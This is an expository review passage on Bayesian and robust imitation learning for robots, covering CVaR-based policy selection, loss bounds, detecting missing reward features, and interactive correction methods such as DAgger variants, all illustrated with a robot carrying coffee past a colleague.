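Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), by Brown and colleagues, combines the average and the tail. It chooses the policy π that maximises

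λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior and ψ(π, R) is the policy's score if R is what the person wants. Setting λ = 1 gives the average rule and λ = 0 gives pure CVaR.

When the robot has a finite number of states and knows how its actions change them, this becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are σ and u(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less. Let pᵢ be the probability of reward function rᵢ, and let ψᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) be the policy's score under it. The programme maximises

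λ Σᵢ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − ψᵢ) / (1 − α) ]

subject to u ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′).

The constraint lets the robot act in a state only as often as it starts there, with probability p₀(s), or arrives from another state s′ by some action a′. The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. The policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in that state. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a personal computer.

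Brown and colleagues first tried this on a factory machine with four stages of wear, where replacing a part is expensive and neglecting it usually costs little but occasionally a great deal. They drew 2,000 possible cost functions and looked at the worst 1%. The policy that maximised average performance never replaced anything. The policy that optimised only CVaR always replaced parts in the most worn stage and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced average performance but greatly improved performance in the worst 1%.

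### Doing no worse than the demonstrator

BROIL can also score a policy by how much better it does than the demonstrator, using ψ(π, R) = score of π under R − score of the demonstrator under R. The plain score and this relative score led to different policies in a small grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration stayed on white cells, which gave some evidence that red was worse but not how much worse, and it left some starting points uncovered. With 2,000 sampled rewards and a tail of 5%, pure CVaR on the plain score took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the detour crossed more of them. Pure CVaR on the relative score avoided red entirely. The demonstrator had never entered a red cell, so a robot that did would score far below the demonstrator under any reward that heavily penalized red.

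This comparison depends on how good the demonstrator is. In the coffee example, the only demonstration is the careless direct trip. A robot that also goes direct scores the same as the worker under either explanation, so the difference is always 0. Going wide would gain 2 if the worker cares about distance but lose 1 otherwise, so the worst tenth of outcomes averages −1. The robot therefore repeats the careless trip to avoid doing worse than the worker.

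In the grid, BROIL had better average and tail performance than a worst-case method and maximum-entropy learning. However, the test scored all the methods under the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so it is weak evidence of how they would compare if the posterior were wrong.

### One close pass in three

BROIL's linear programme can produce a randomised policy, as it does in the coffee example. The table compares this policy with the two fixed routes, using a tail of 10%.

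| Robot's choice | If the worker cares about distance | If the worker cares only about speed | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | −2 | 0 | −0.28 | −2 |
| Always wide | 0 | −1 | −0.86 | −1 |
| Direct one trip in three | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

If the robot goes direct on a third of its trips, it scores −0.67 on average whatever the worker wants, which is the best CVaR it can reach. Any λ below about 0.78 gives this same policy, and any higher value makes the robot go direct every time.

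The mixture is a good hedge, but if the worker does care about distance, the robot still passes too close to the colleague on one trip in three. CVaR does not detect this because ψ is already an average over trips, and matching feature totals fails for the same reason.

A designer could forbid random choices, or compute the tail over individual trips as well as explanations. The mixture's worst tenth would then average −1.47, so the robot would always go wide. But after a second careless demonstration, the probability of "cares about distance" drops to about 0.026, the direct route's CVaR improves to −0.52, and the robot goes direct every time under either version of the rule. A large enough gain in speed can always outweigh a small enough probability of harm. If coffee must never come within 20 cm of a face, the robot needs that as a hard limit, separate from the score.

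### Learning from rankings

More information can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the worker watches a wide trip and the careless direct one, then says the wide one was better. If the worker's judgement follows the same noisy model with β = 1, this answer raises the probability of "cares about distance" from 0.14 to 0.35. The direct route now averages −0.70 and the wide route −0.65, so even a robot that maximises the average takes the wide route.

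Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use such rankings to compute a posterior quickly. In their method, Bayesian REX, the probability that a person prefers path j to path i is

exp(β R(j)) / [ exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)) ].

Classic Bayesian inference from demonstrations has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward and compare the demonstrator's behaviour with it. Bayesian REX uses rankings instead. Each ranking compares two recorded paths, so the program only has to add up the rewards along each path. It also learns a short list of features from the recordings first, so it only has to infer their weights. With 66 rankings of Atari game recordings, Bayesian REX produced 100,000 sampled rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, while the classic method would have needed more than ten hours to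 produce one.

Rankings also let a robot learn from mediocre demonstrations, if someone can tell which are better. In small test worlds, Bayesian REX did much better than the classic method when all the demonstrations were flawed, but much worse when it had more than five perfect demonstrations and no human rankings.

### Robots with continuous movements

BROIL's linear programme needs a finite list of states, which a robot arm doesn't have. Javed and colleagues therefore developed PG-BROIL, which adapts the objective to policy-gradient learning, in which a robot tries a policy many times and adjusts it towards actions that worked well. PG-BROIL scores each batch of trials under every sampled reward, finds which rewards fall into the tail, and gives those extra weight when adjusting the policy. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable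 one outside it. The extra scoring takes computing time but no more trials.

In one simulated task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and it learned from three rankings of human demonstrations. With PG-BROIL, it collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border. With the average reward from Bayesian REX, it collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. That average gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, because the preferred demonstrations included both. Many individual reward functions in the posterior gave no reward for being in the white area, so a robot that hedged against them had to pick up rubbish.

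A simulated arm then had to reach a target near a region that the demonstrations never entered. The arm spent 1.7 steps per run in that region when trained with PG-BROIL, compared with 13.5 when trained on the average reward. It spent about as long at the target with either method. The results varied widely between runs. In an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

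The values of λ were 0.8 for the rubbish, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing. For the rubbish and the boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value they found, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward has no direct way to identify it. Setting λ = 0 isn't reliably safe, since learning sometimes became unstable near zero. In a navigation task, λ = 0.2 did better than λ = 0 on both the average and the tail.

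### When the posterior matters more than the rule

A newer test shows how much these rules depend on the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, an approximate method fast enough to learn from raw images. The paper compares it with an older approximation, AVRIL, and with a slow reference method that samples the true posterior. The table shows results from 100 random grids, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible. The last column gives the average over the worst 10% of the reference posterior.

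| Posterior | Rule | True score | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| Reference | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

Using CVaR made little difference when the posterior was good, and its small gains in the tail were within the margin of error. With AVRIL, it improved the policy from worse than random to mediocre. AVRIL was overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for QVIRL. CVaR therefore helped most when the posterior was worst, but using a better posterior helped far more than adding CVaR.

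The policy that was best under the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and this policy freely crossed the others. CVaR penalises a policy for entering states whose rewards are uncertain, even if those states are harmless.

CVaR can also guard against a change in working conditions. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty during training if the policy's worst outcomes violate a safety requirement, typically because the demonstrator worked under different conditions. This accounts for disturbances to the robot's movement, but not for uncertainty about what the worker wanted.

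### Putting a bound on the loss

Before anyone uses a learned policy, it would help to know how far it might fall short of what the demonstrator wanted. Brown and Niekum estimate this by sampling rewards from the posterior. For each reward, their program computes the loss, which is the best possible score minus the policy's score. It then sorts the losses and takes a high percentile, moving up a few places to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

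In 200 random grids, one demonstration gave an average bound of 0.94, and the true loss stayed below the bound in 98% of cases across the tests. An earlier bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations for the same guarantee. The new bound needs fewer partly because it makes stronger assumptions, relying on the noisily rational model to set aside unlikely rewards.

The same idea can expose a policy that exploits a flaw in the learned reward. In the Atari game Beam Rider, Bayesian REX predicted an average return of 102.5 for a policy that did nothing, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played. Doing nothing made the game last very long, and the learned reward apparently increased slightly as the game went on. But the do-nothing policy's 5% VaR was −1,557, far below that of any of the four that played.

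The bound was misleading in Breakout, where a policy that scored 401 points had a 5% VaR of −370 and one that never released the ball had a VaR of 1.0. The high-scoring policy played far better than any demonstration, so the posterior still contained rewards under which its unfamiliar play was bad. Adding one ranked recording from each policy corrected the order. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is dangerous or merely that it is unlike the demonstrations.

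*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses the bound to decide when the robot has seen enough demonstrations. In a small grid with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six. The method in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also chooses the situations in which to request demonstrations. It aims for a policy whose loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper proves bounds on the average number of demonstrations needed for finite problems in which the robot already knows β.

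### What the guarantees take for granted

These probabilities cover only the rewards on the robot's list, so a 95% bound on the loss doesn't account for the laptop if none of those rewards includes it. The worst-case rule has the same limitation, because its adversary can choose only rewards on the list.

The prior can also introduce unintended bias. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 in each state as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before the robot has seen any demonstrations. They propose priors that treat the policies equally.

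The model of the demonstrator matters just as much. Brown and Niekum tested demonstrators who chose actions at random in 20% of steps. When the program assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable (1 < β ≤ 10), the bounds held in nearly all cases. With β = 50, the bounds were tighter but often fell below the true loss, because the program treated random mistakes as deliberate choices.

CVaR cannot correct for a wrong value of β. With β = 5, the robot almost rules out "cares about distance" after one careless trip. The worst tenth of outcomes on the direct route then averages only −0.0009, so the robot calculates almost no risk and takes that route. With β = 0.1, the wide route scores better even on average. A designer who doesn't know how reliable the worker is could run the calculation for several values of β and let the robot take the direct route only if it scores better for every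 value.

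## Noticing what the robot's model of the goal leaves out

Every method described so far compares the explanations on the robot's list with each other. If the list leaves out what the worker cares about, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the robot divides them among wrong explanations. Further demonstrations can then bring the probability of one of these close to 1.

Suppose the worker cares about the colleague, but the robot can explain a trip only by a concern for speed or for the laptop. Its model contains three routes, which score as follows.

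| Route | If the worker cares about speed | If the worker cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | −2 |
| Around the laptop | −1 | 0 |
| Around the colleague | −2 | −1 |

The worker goes around the colleague ten times. With β = 1, each trip is about 2.7 times as likely under the laptop explanation as under the speed explanation, so after ten trips the robot assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the worker caring about the laptop.

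But the laptop explanation fits the ten trips poorly. A worker who cared about the laptop would usually go around it, and would go around the colleague on only 24% of trips. A worker who picked routes at random would go around the colleague on 33%. The ten trips are therefore about 22 times as likely under random choice as under the explanation the robot has settled on. If someone then removes the laptop, the robot no longer has a reason to keep clear of the colleague.

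### Asking whether any explanation fits

Bobu and colleagues turn this kind of mismatch into a warning. Their robot infers β together with the weights w, instead of fixing β in advance. After each demonstration ξ with feature totals f(ξ), it updates a joint probability b:

b_new(w, β) ∝ b(w, β) × exp(β w · f(ξ)) / Z(w, β),

where Z(w, β) adds up exp(β w · f) over the paths the person could have taken. If β is most probably low whatever the weights are, then no explanation on the list accounts for the behaviour well.

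If the robot in the example starts by treating β = 0.1 and β = 1 as equally likely, then after the ten trips it gives β = 0.1 a probability of 97%. The probability of the laptop explanation drops from near certainty to 74%. The low value is more probable under both explanations, which suggests that neither is right. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence when they use it this way.

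The data determine only the product of β and the weights, so the method scales the weight vector to length 1 to make β comparable between explanations. However, β still doesn't show whether a poor fit comes from the person or from something missing from the robot's model of the goal.

The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working on something together with a person should then stop and ask. They suggest that a robot that receives occasional corrections while it assists someone nearby may ignore a correction it cannot explain and carry on. Ignoring the correction seems risky when the robot is carrying hot coffee. If the person pushes the arm away from their face and the robot cannot explain the push, it would return to the path the person had just objected to.

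### Twelve people and a cup

To test the idea, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The three features on the robot's list were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The program compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, using 1,500 sample paths to represent all the paths the person could have taken.

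| Instruction | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high β from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every goal |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β from some demonstrations, low β for every goal from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right goal from all 12 |

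Two people came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 laptop demonstrations, it still found the right goal, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The table task was harder because the feature added up the cup's height over the whole path. The best path by that measure drops to the table immediately and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their movements as noisy even though nothing was wrong with them.

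From the starting position in the third row, the method fails in the way that matters most for the coffee scene. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could explain those demonstrations well, so β stayed high and did not indicate that a feature was missing. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did reveal the missing feature. The check therefore works only if some demonstrations separate the missing feature from the ones the robot knows.

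### Pushes the robot cannot explain

People also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. Methods for learning from such corrections usually assume that the robot's features can explain every push. If the colleague twists the gripper to level the cup, the arm may also move down a little, and a robot whose features include height but not tilt learns to carry cups lower.

Bobu and colleagues estimate β for a push from its efficiency. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows, and then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

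β = k / [ 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ],

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ describes how much people dislike effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9 would have done, the difference of squares is 19. If a push of 2 would have done, it is 96, so β is about five times lower. Such a wasteful push suggests that the person was after something else.

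The robot then changes its weights by

w_new = w + α · p · [ f(corrected path) − f(planned path) ],

where α is a learning rate and p is the probability that the known features explain the push. Older methods amount to setting p = 1. To relate β to p, the program needs recorded pushes for which somebody already knows whether the robot's features cover them, so a designer has to collect examples of unexplained pushes beforehand. Twelve further people supplied these by making one correction at a time. Their pushes got significantly higher values of β when the robot knew the feature they were correcting.

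In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that held the cup too high in two tasks and at a tilt in the other two. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. When the feature was included, estimating β instead of assuming a fixed value made no significant difference to how close the robot's path came to the desired one (p = 0.9991), but when it was missing, estimating β brought the path significantly closer (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning.

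Users saw no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted. This is to be expected, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson. A robot with no feature for tilt still can't learn to keep the cup level.

### When a gap looks like noise

Bobu and colleagues consider their method's biggest limitation to be that it can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behaviour. The problem gets worse as the robot's list of features gets richer, because a flexible reward function can nearly always account for a single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no single explanation fits them all. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in the noisily rational model. The people who lowered the cup gradually may have had a different idea of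 "close to the table".

A low β also doesn't show whether the worker was consistent, because β measures only how well the behaviour scores on the robot's own features. It can be low for a clumsy worker, whose routes vary, or for one who consistently follows a purpose the robot doesn't know about. The worker's consistency can help distinguish the two. In the opening example, the worker took the same route ten times, which someone choosing at random among three routes would do only once in about 20,000 attempts.

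### A separate β for each feature

Merker and colleagues make consistency the signal in their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). It gives each feature i its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp( β₁w₁f₁(ξ) + β₂w₂f₂(ξ) + … ).

A worker carrying a cup can be careful about its tilt but careless about the laptop on the same trip. Across demonstrations, the features a demonstrator attends to should vary less than the ones they neglect.

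Some features naturally vary more than others, so the program needs a baseline for each one. Before the teaching, it simulates a group of demonstrators for every possible subset of the features, with each group attending to its own subset. It repeatedly draws ten demonstrations from each group and measures each feature's variance. This yields two reference distributions per feature, one for people who attend to it and one for people who don't.

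Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the worker neglected the distance to the laptop. In the real demonstrations that distance varies a lot, and the observed variance is eight times as likely under the "neglected" distribution as under the "attended" one. The odds of neglect rise from 0.3/0.7 to about 3.4, a probability of 0.77. The program makes this comparison for every combination of features and picks the most probable combination.

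A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, so the robot does not ask about forks and apples. The robot then uses a fixed sentence to ask for more demonstrations, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

Finally, the robot learns from both sets of demonstrations but relies on each for different features. For the original demonstrations, it assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others. For the new ones, it does the reverse. The robot therefore learns about tilt from the original trips and about the laptop from the new ones.

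### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then up to five more on request. When they neglected one feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about random features did, and nearly as well as a version that knew the neglected feature from the start. When they neglected two, ASQ still did better than random requests, but how much better depended on which two. When the demonstrators ignored the height above the table, their demonstrations still scored well, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

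Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing how it would currently do the task, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible paths. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its own attempt. The differences were statistically significant, but the gain was small.

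The comparison also mixes two effects, because the program used the separate β values only when the robot had named the feature. Without those values, the demonstrations from that condition made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So most of the measured benefit came from knowing which feature to trust the new demonstrations for, and the study doesn't clearly show that the explanation improved the demonstrations themselves.

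After hearing which feature the robot was unsure about, people varied more on the other features, as if they had relaxed about them, but they also differed more from each other on the feature the robot had named. In the task about distance from the person, the standard deviation was 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance. Some took "uncertain about distance" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. Workload was about the same in all three conditions. Five people preferred to hear the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

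### What variance leaves open

The robot has to ask the worker about high variance, because it could come from indifference, inattention or clumsiness. It may even be deliberate, for example if the worker stayed further away whenever the laptop was open.

However, its question can influence the demonstrations. A worker who doesn't care about the laptop but is asked to focus on it will probably do something deliberate with it. The program then gives those demonstrations a high β for the laptop and may learn a preference the worker never had. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. This would be an easy improvement, though the error is harmless in the case of a laptop.

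Low variance can mislead the robot more dangerously, because the robot then asks no questions. If the colleague always sits in the same chair and every trip starts and ends at the same points, the distance between cup and colleague may hardly vary, whether or not the worker is paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues recognise that a feature can stay constant because the demonstrations gave it no reason to change, but their detector treats low variance as a sign that the worker was attending to the feature.

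The reference distributions can correct this only if they come from the same room. In a simulation with the chair and the end points fixed, attentive and inattentive workers would both produce little variance. The observed value would fit both distributions about equally well, so the probability of neglect would stay at 0.3. The distributions in the ASQ simulations came from a pool with 5,000 pairs of start and end points. Compared with distributions from such varied tasks, a small variance caused by a fixed chair looks like careful attention. The simplest remedy is to move the chair between demonstrations.

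The method also needs the right feature on its list. If the list omits distance from the colleague, there is no variance to measure and no question to ask. The language model can also remove a feature that belongs there. In the ASQ tests, it was instructed to reject a feature if it was unclear whether it would meaningfully affect behaviour. This keeps questions short, but it would tend to remove hazards peculiar to one workshop, such as a stack of original drawings. Situational confidence and ASQ therefore complement each other, since a low β can indicate that something is missing but not what it is, and ASQ can identify a neglected feature only if it is already on the list.

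### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration relies on someone who has already had trouble showing the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot offer two paths, and the person picks the better one. Based on its diagnosis, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The two paths will usually differ on the neglected features.

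In simulation, this approach beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and a sentence naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked best together. Participants found the comparisons much less physically demanding than an earlier group had found guiding the arm, but overall workload was not significantly lower.

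Naming a single feature also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. The answers taught the robot that the feature mattered but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. A robot told only about distance from the colleague could give too little weight to keeping the cup level.

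Mistakes in the diagnosis also carry over. If the robot wrongly decides that the worker neglected the laptop, it discards a correct lesson and has to relearn it from the answers. If it wrongly decides that a feature is irrelevant, it starts with strong evidence against the truth. How often this would happen with real people is unknown, because Merker and colleagues gave the program the correct diagnosis in this study, and the robot in the Franka study always named the right feature. The detector has so far worked only on simulated demonstrators whose inattention took the form it was built to find.

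### Reading a brief push

A person can also push the robot to direct what it does now, without changing its estimate of the goal. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) sorts pushes lasting half a second to two seconds into five intentions: guide the arm along another path, yield more space, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. The program estimates the force and point of contact from the joint torques, so the arm needs no extra force sensor. A small neural network then infers the intention and, where relevant, an amount, such as how far to move or how much to slow down.

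The average F1 score was 0.904, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. On rearranged layouts it was 0.871. The score stayed high there mainly because the program describes each push relative to the arm's direction of motion. When it used fixed room coordinates instead, the score on new layouts fell to 0.614.

Some errors do more harm than others. The program often confused "guide" with "yield", because people express both by pushing the arm sideways. "Yield" enlarges the zone that the robot keeps clear, whereas "guide" bends only the next part of the path. If the program reads "yield" as "guide", someone who wants more room might get it only once and have to push again. The program also misread 11% of the pushes that meant "stop". Song and colleagues distinguish this software stop from a hardware safety stop, and the error rate is too high for the software stop to replace the hardware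 one.

TATIC assigns every push to one of its five intentions, even if the colleague nudges the arm for another reason, such as a tilted cup. Song and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the list is fixed and that TATIC doesn't adapt to individual people. A check like situational confidence would suit this system, since the robot could pause when a push fits none of the five intentions well. Song and colleagues also used TATIC while a person and a robot took a desktop computer apart, but they report no success rate for that trial.

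### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot detects that its list of features is incomplete, someone has to supply the missing feature. In one method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach "don't hold the cup over the laptop", the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a function whose value falls along each of these traces. A few traces can be enough because each one covers a single feature rather than the whole task.

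Even such a trace can be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose that the person instead move the laptop until the robot's original path becomes acceptable. Because the robot's movement stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit.

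They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop. Every model learned from traces of the robot's movement to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When the laptop was moved away from the cup in the traces, a model built on the gripper's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature, while two models that were more flexible learned to avoid too wide an area. Some models also learned that the laptop matters only when the robot carries an open cup, which the older method could not represent.

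Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would find such edits natural. Their system uses virtual objects, which makes teaching safer. With real objects, a person teaching a robot to keep coffee away from a face would have to start by holding the coffee near one.

A person can name what is missing more directly in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns from demonstrations how much each feature counts. Across seven scenarios in a small grid world, this method, FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 means the best possible path. A method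 that could only add features scored 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening.

In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX highest for understanding what they meant. But they all taught preferences chosen in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, which a language model would predict anyway. FLEX does worse on personal or counterintuitive preferences, and it ignores the amount in a remark like "stay even further away". Its ability to remove features carries the same risk as the masks in Masked IRL.

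FLEX depends on someone seeing the robot do the wrong thing. In the study, participants watched the robot in simulation because some competing methods moved the arm erratically. A workshop could take the same precaution by showing the planned path on a screen, with the colleague in the chair, before the robot carries a full cup.

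## When the robot should ask or hand back control

Showing the robot's planned path on a screen helps only if someone watches it and objects to mistakes. That person can also tell the robot what it should have done. These corrections are useful because ordinary demonstrations contain few of the states that a robot reaches through its own mistakes.

### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), designed by Ross and colleagues, is the standard way to collect these corrections. The worker first gives ordinary demonstrations, and the robot trains a policy on them. The robot then does the task with that policy, and for every state it reaches, the worker supplies the action they would have taken. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the worker as judging whether they agree with the robot's action and, if not, what it should have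 done. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains the next policy on the whole collection, and repeats. After several rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best on held-back tests.

Without such corrections, the extra cost of copying errors can grow with the square of H, the number of steps. DAgger can reduce this to roughly linear growth in H. If the robot controls the arm for the first few steps of a run and the worker controls it for the rest, leaving the robot in control for one more step adds a cost only if its action at that step is wrong. This happens with probability ε, averaged over the run, and the worker can then limit the added cost to u. Going from full worker control to full robot control takes H such extensions, so the total extra cost is at most uεH.

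DAgger lowers ε by training on the states the robot itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × H, at least one of the trained policies has an error rate, in the states it reaches, close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve on all the collected data.

The benefit disappears if the worker can't repair a mistake, such as spilled coffee. In that case u may be as large as H, which would make the bound no better than the one for plain behaviour cloning.

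DAgger also needs the unready policy to move the arm, because only that policy's mistakes lead to the states that need labels. Ross et al. let the worker control some steps in early rounds, when the policy makes many more mistakes, but the version that often did best in their experiments gives the robot full control from the second round on. That was harmless in their video games, but DAgger can record a colleague's reactions to a drifting arm only if the colleague sits next to one, which puts them at risk.

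### Who decides when a person takes over

In later variants, a person takes control partway through a run, and the program learns from what they do until they hand back control. The variants differ in what triggers the handover.

In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take control. They can respond to anything they notice, including things that no sensor measures, but they have to watch every run from beginning to end.

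EnsembleDAgger trains several policies on the same data and calls for help when their proposed actions differ widely. The policies tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. But they can all make the same mistake, for instance if they have all learned to find a cup by looking for the bowl that stood next to it in the demonstrations. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that disagreement can also be harmless, since there are many good ways to grasp a cup.

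ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail, which the robot learns from its own failures. Oh and Matsubara (2024) report in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* that this can take hundreds of collisions. They compared these triggers with their own method, DPIIL, in a simulation with a program as the demonstrator. A small disc had to pass through two gaps, 3 cm and 1.5 cm wide, without touching the walls.

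| Method | What triggers the handover | Success during training | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Chance | 52% | 79% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement between policies | 73% | 96% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Risk learned from collisions | 78% | 95% |
| HG-DAgger | The demonstrator, timed to prevent failures | Treated as the ideal | 60% |
| DPIIL | Disagreement where the demonstrator slowed down | 96% | 100% |

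HG-DAgger produced the weakest policy of the five because the cautious demonstrator kept taking over in the same area, so the policy learned little about other areas. A real person might spread their corrections more widely. DPIIL failed less often during training than EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, which matters most to anyone sitting next to the robot while it learns. After training, it was not significantly better than either.

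### Slowing down as a sign of danger

DPIIL relies on a habit that most people have. They move quickly through open space and slow down where a small error would cause a collision. Oh and Matsubara train a network on the demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's speed in each state, as an average μ and a standard deviation σ. In the better of their two versions, the risk in a state is

risk = (variance of the policies' proposed actions) / (μ + σ).

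The robot hands back control when the disagreement between its policies, divided by the worker's speed plus the spread in that speed, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the worker moves the cup at 40 ± 10 cm a second over the empty part of the table and at 8 ± 2 cm a second past a colleague's elbow. The divisor is 50 over the empty table and 10 at the elbow, so the same disagreement counts five times as much at the elbow. The robot can therefore be fairly unsure about its route over the empty table without interrupting the worker. As it collects more corrections near the elbow, its policies come to agree there too, and it stops handing back control.

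Four people with robotics experience then taught a real arm to reach for a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. All of the training runs with DPIIL succeeded, but only about 40% of those with EnsembleDAgger did, because its policies often produced similar actions just before a collision. After two rounds of corrections, the policies trained with DPIIL succeeded in every test run, compared with 42.5% and 55% for EnsembleDAgger. People also had to take over less often with DPIIL, on average 10.5 times instead of 16.5 in the shaft task and 16 instead of 20.3 in the ring task.

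These conditions were favourable because the four people had practised until they succeeded consistently, and the threshold was low enough to put about half of the training states under human control.

If the worker slowed down only because the controls were awkward, the robot makes an unnecessary request, which does little harm. The dangerous error is to miss a hazard because the worker moved fast. Oh and Matsubara mention people who value speed over safety, but a careful expert could mislead the robot too. The expert may pass a seated colleague quickly because they can see the colleague leaning back. If the chair was empty during the demonstration, the expert had no reason to slow down there.

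### An arm that gives way

An unsure robot can also use less force, without involving anyone, by lowering its arm's stiffness, which is how strongly the arm pulls back towards its planned position when pushed away. Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives*, made stiffness depend on how well the demonstrations cover the situation.

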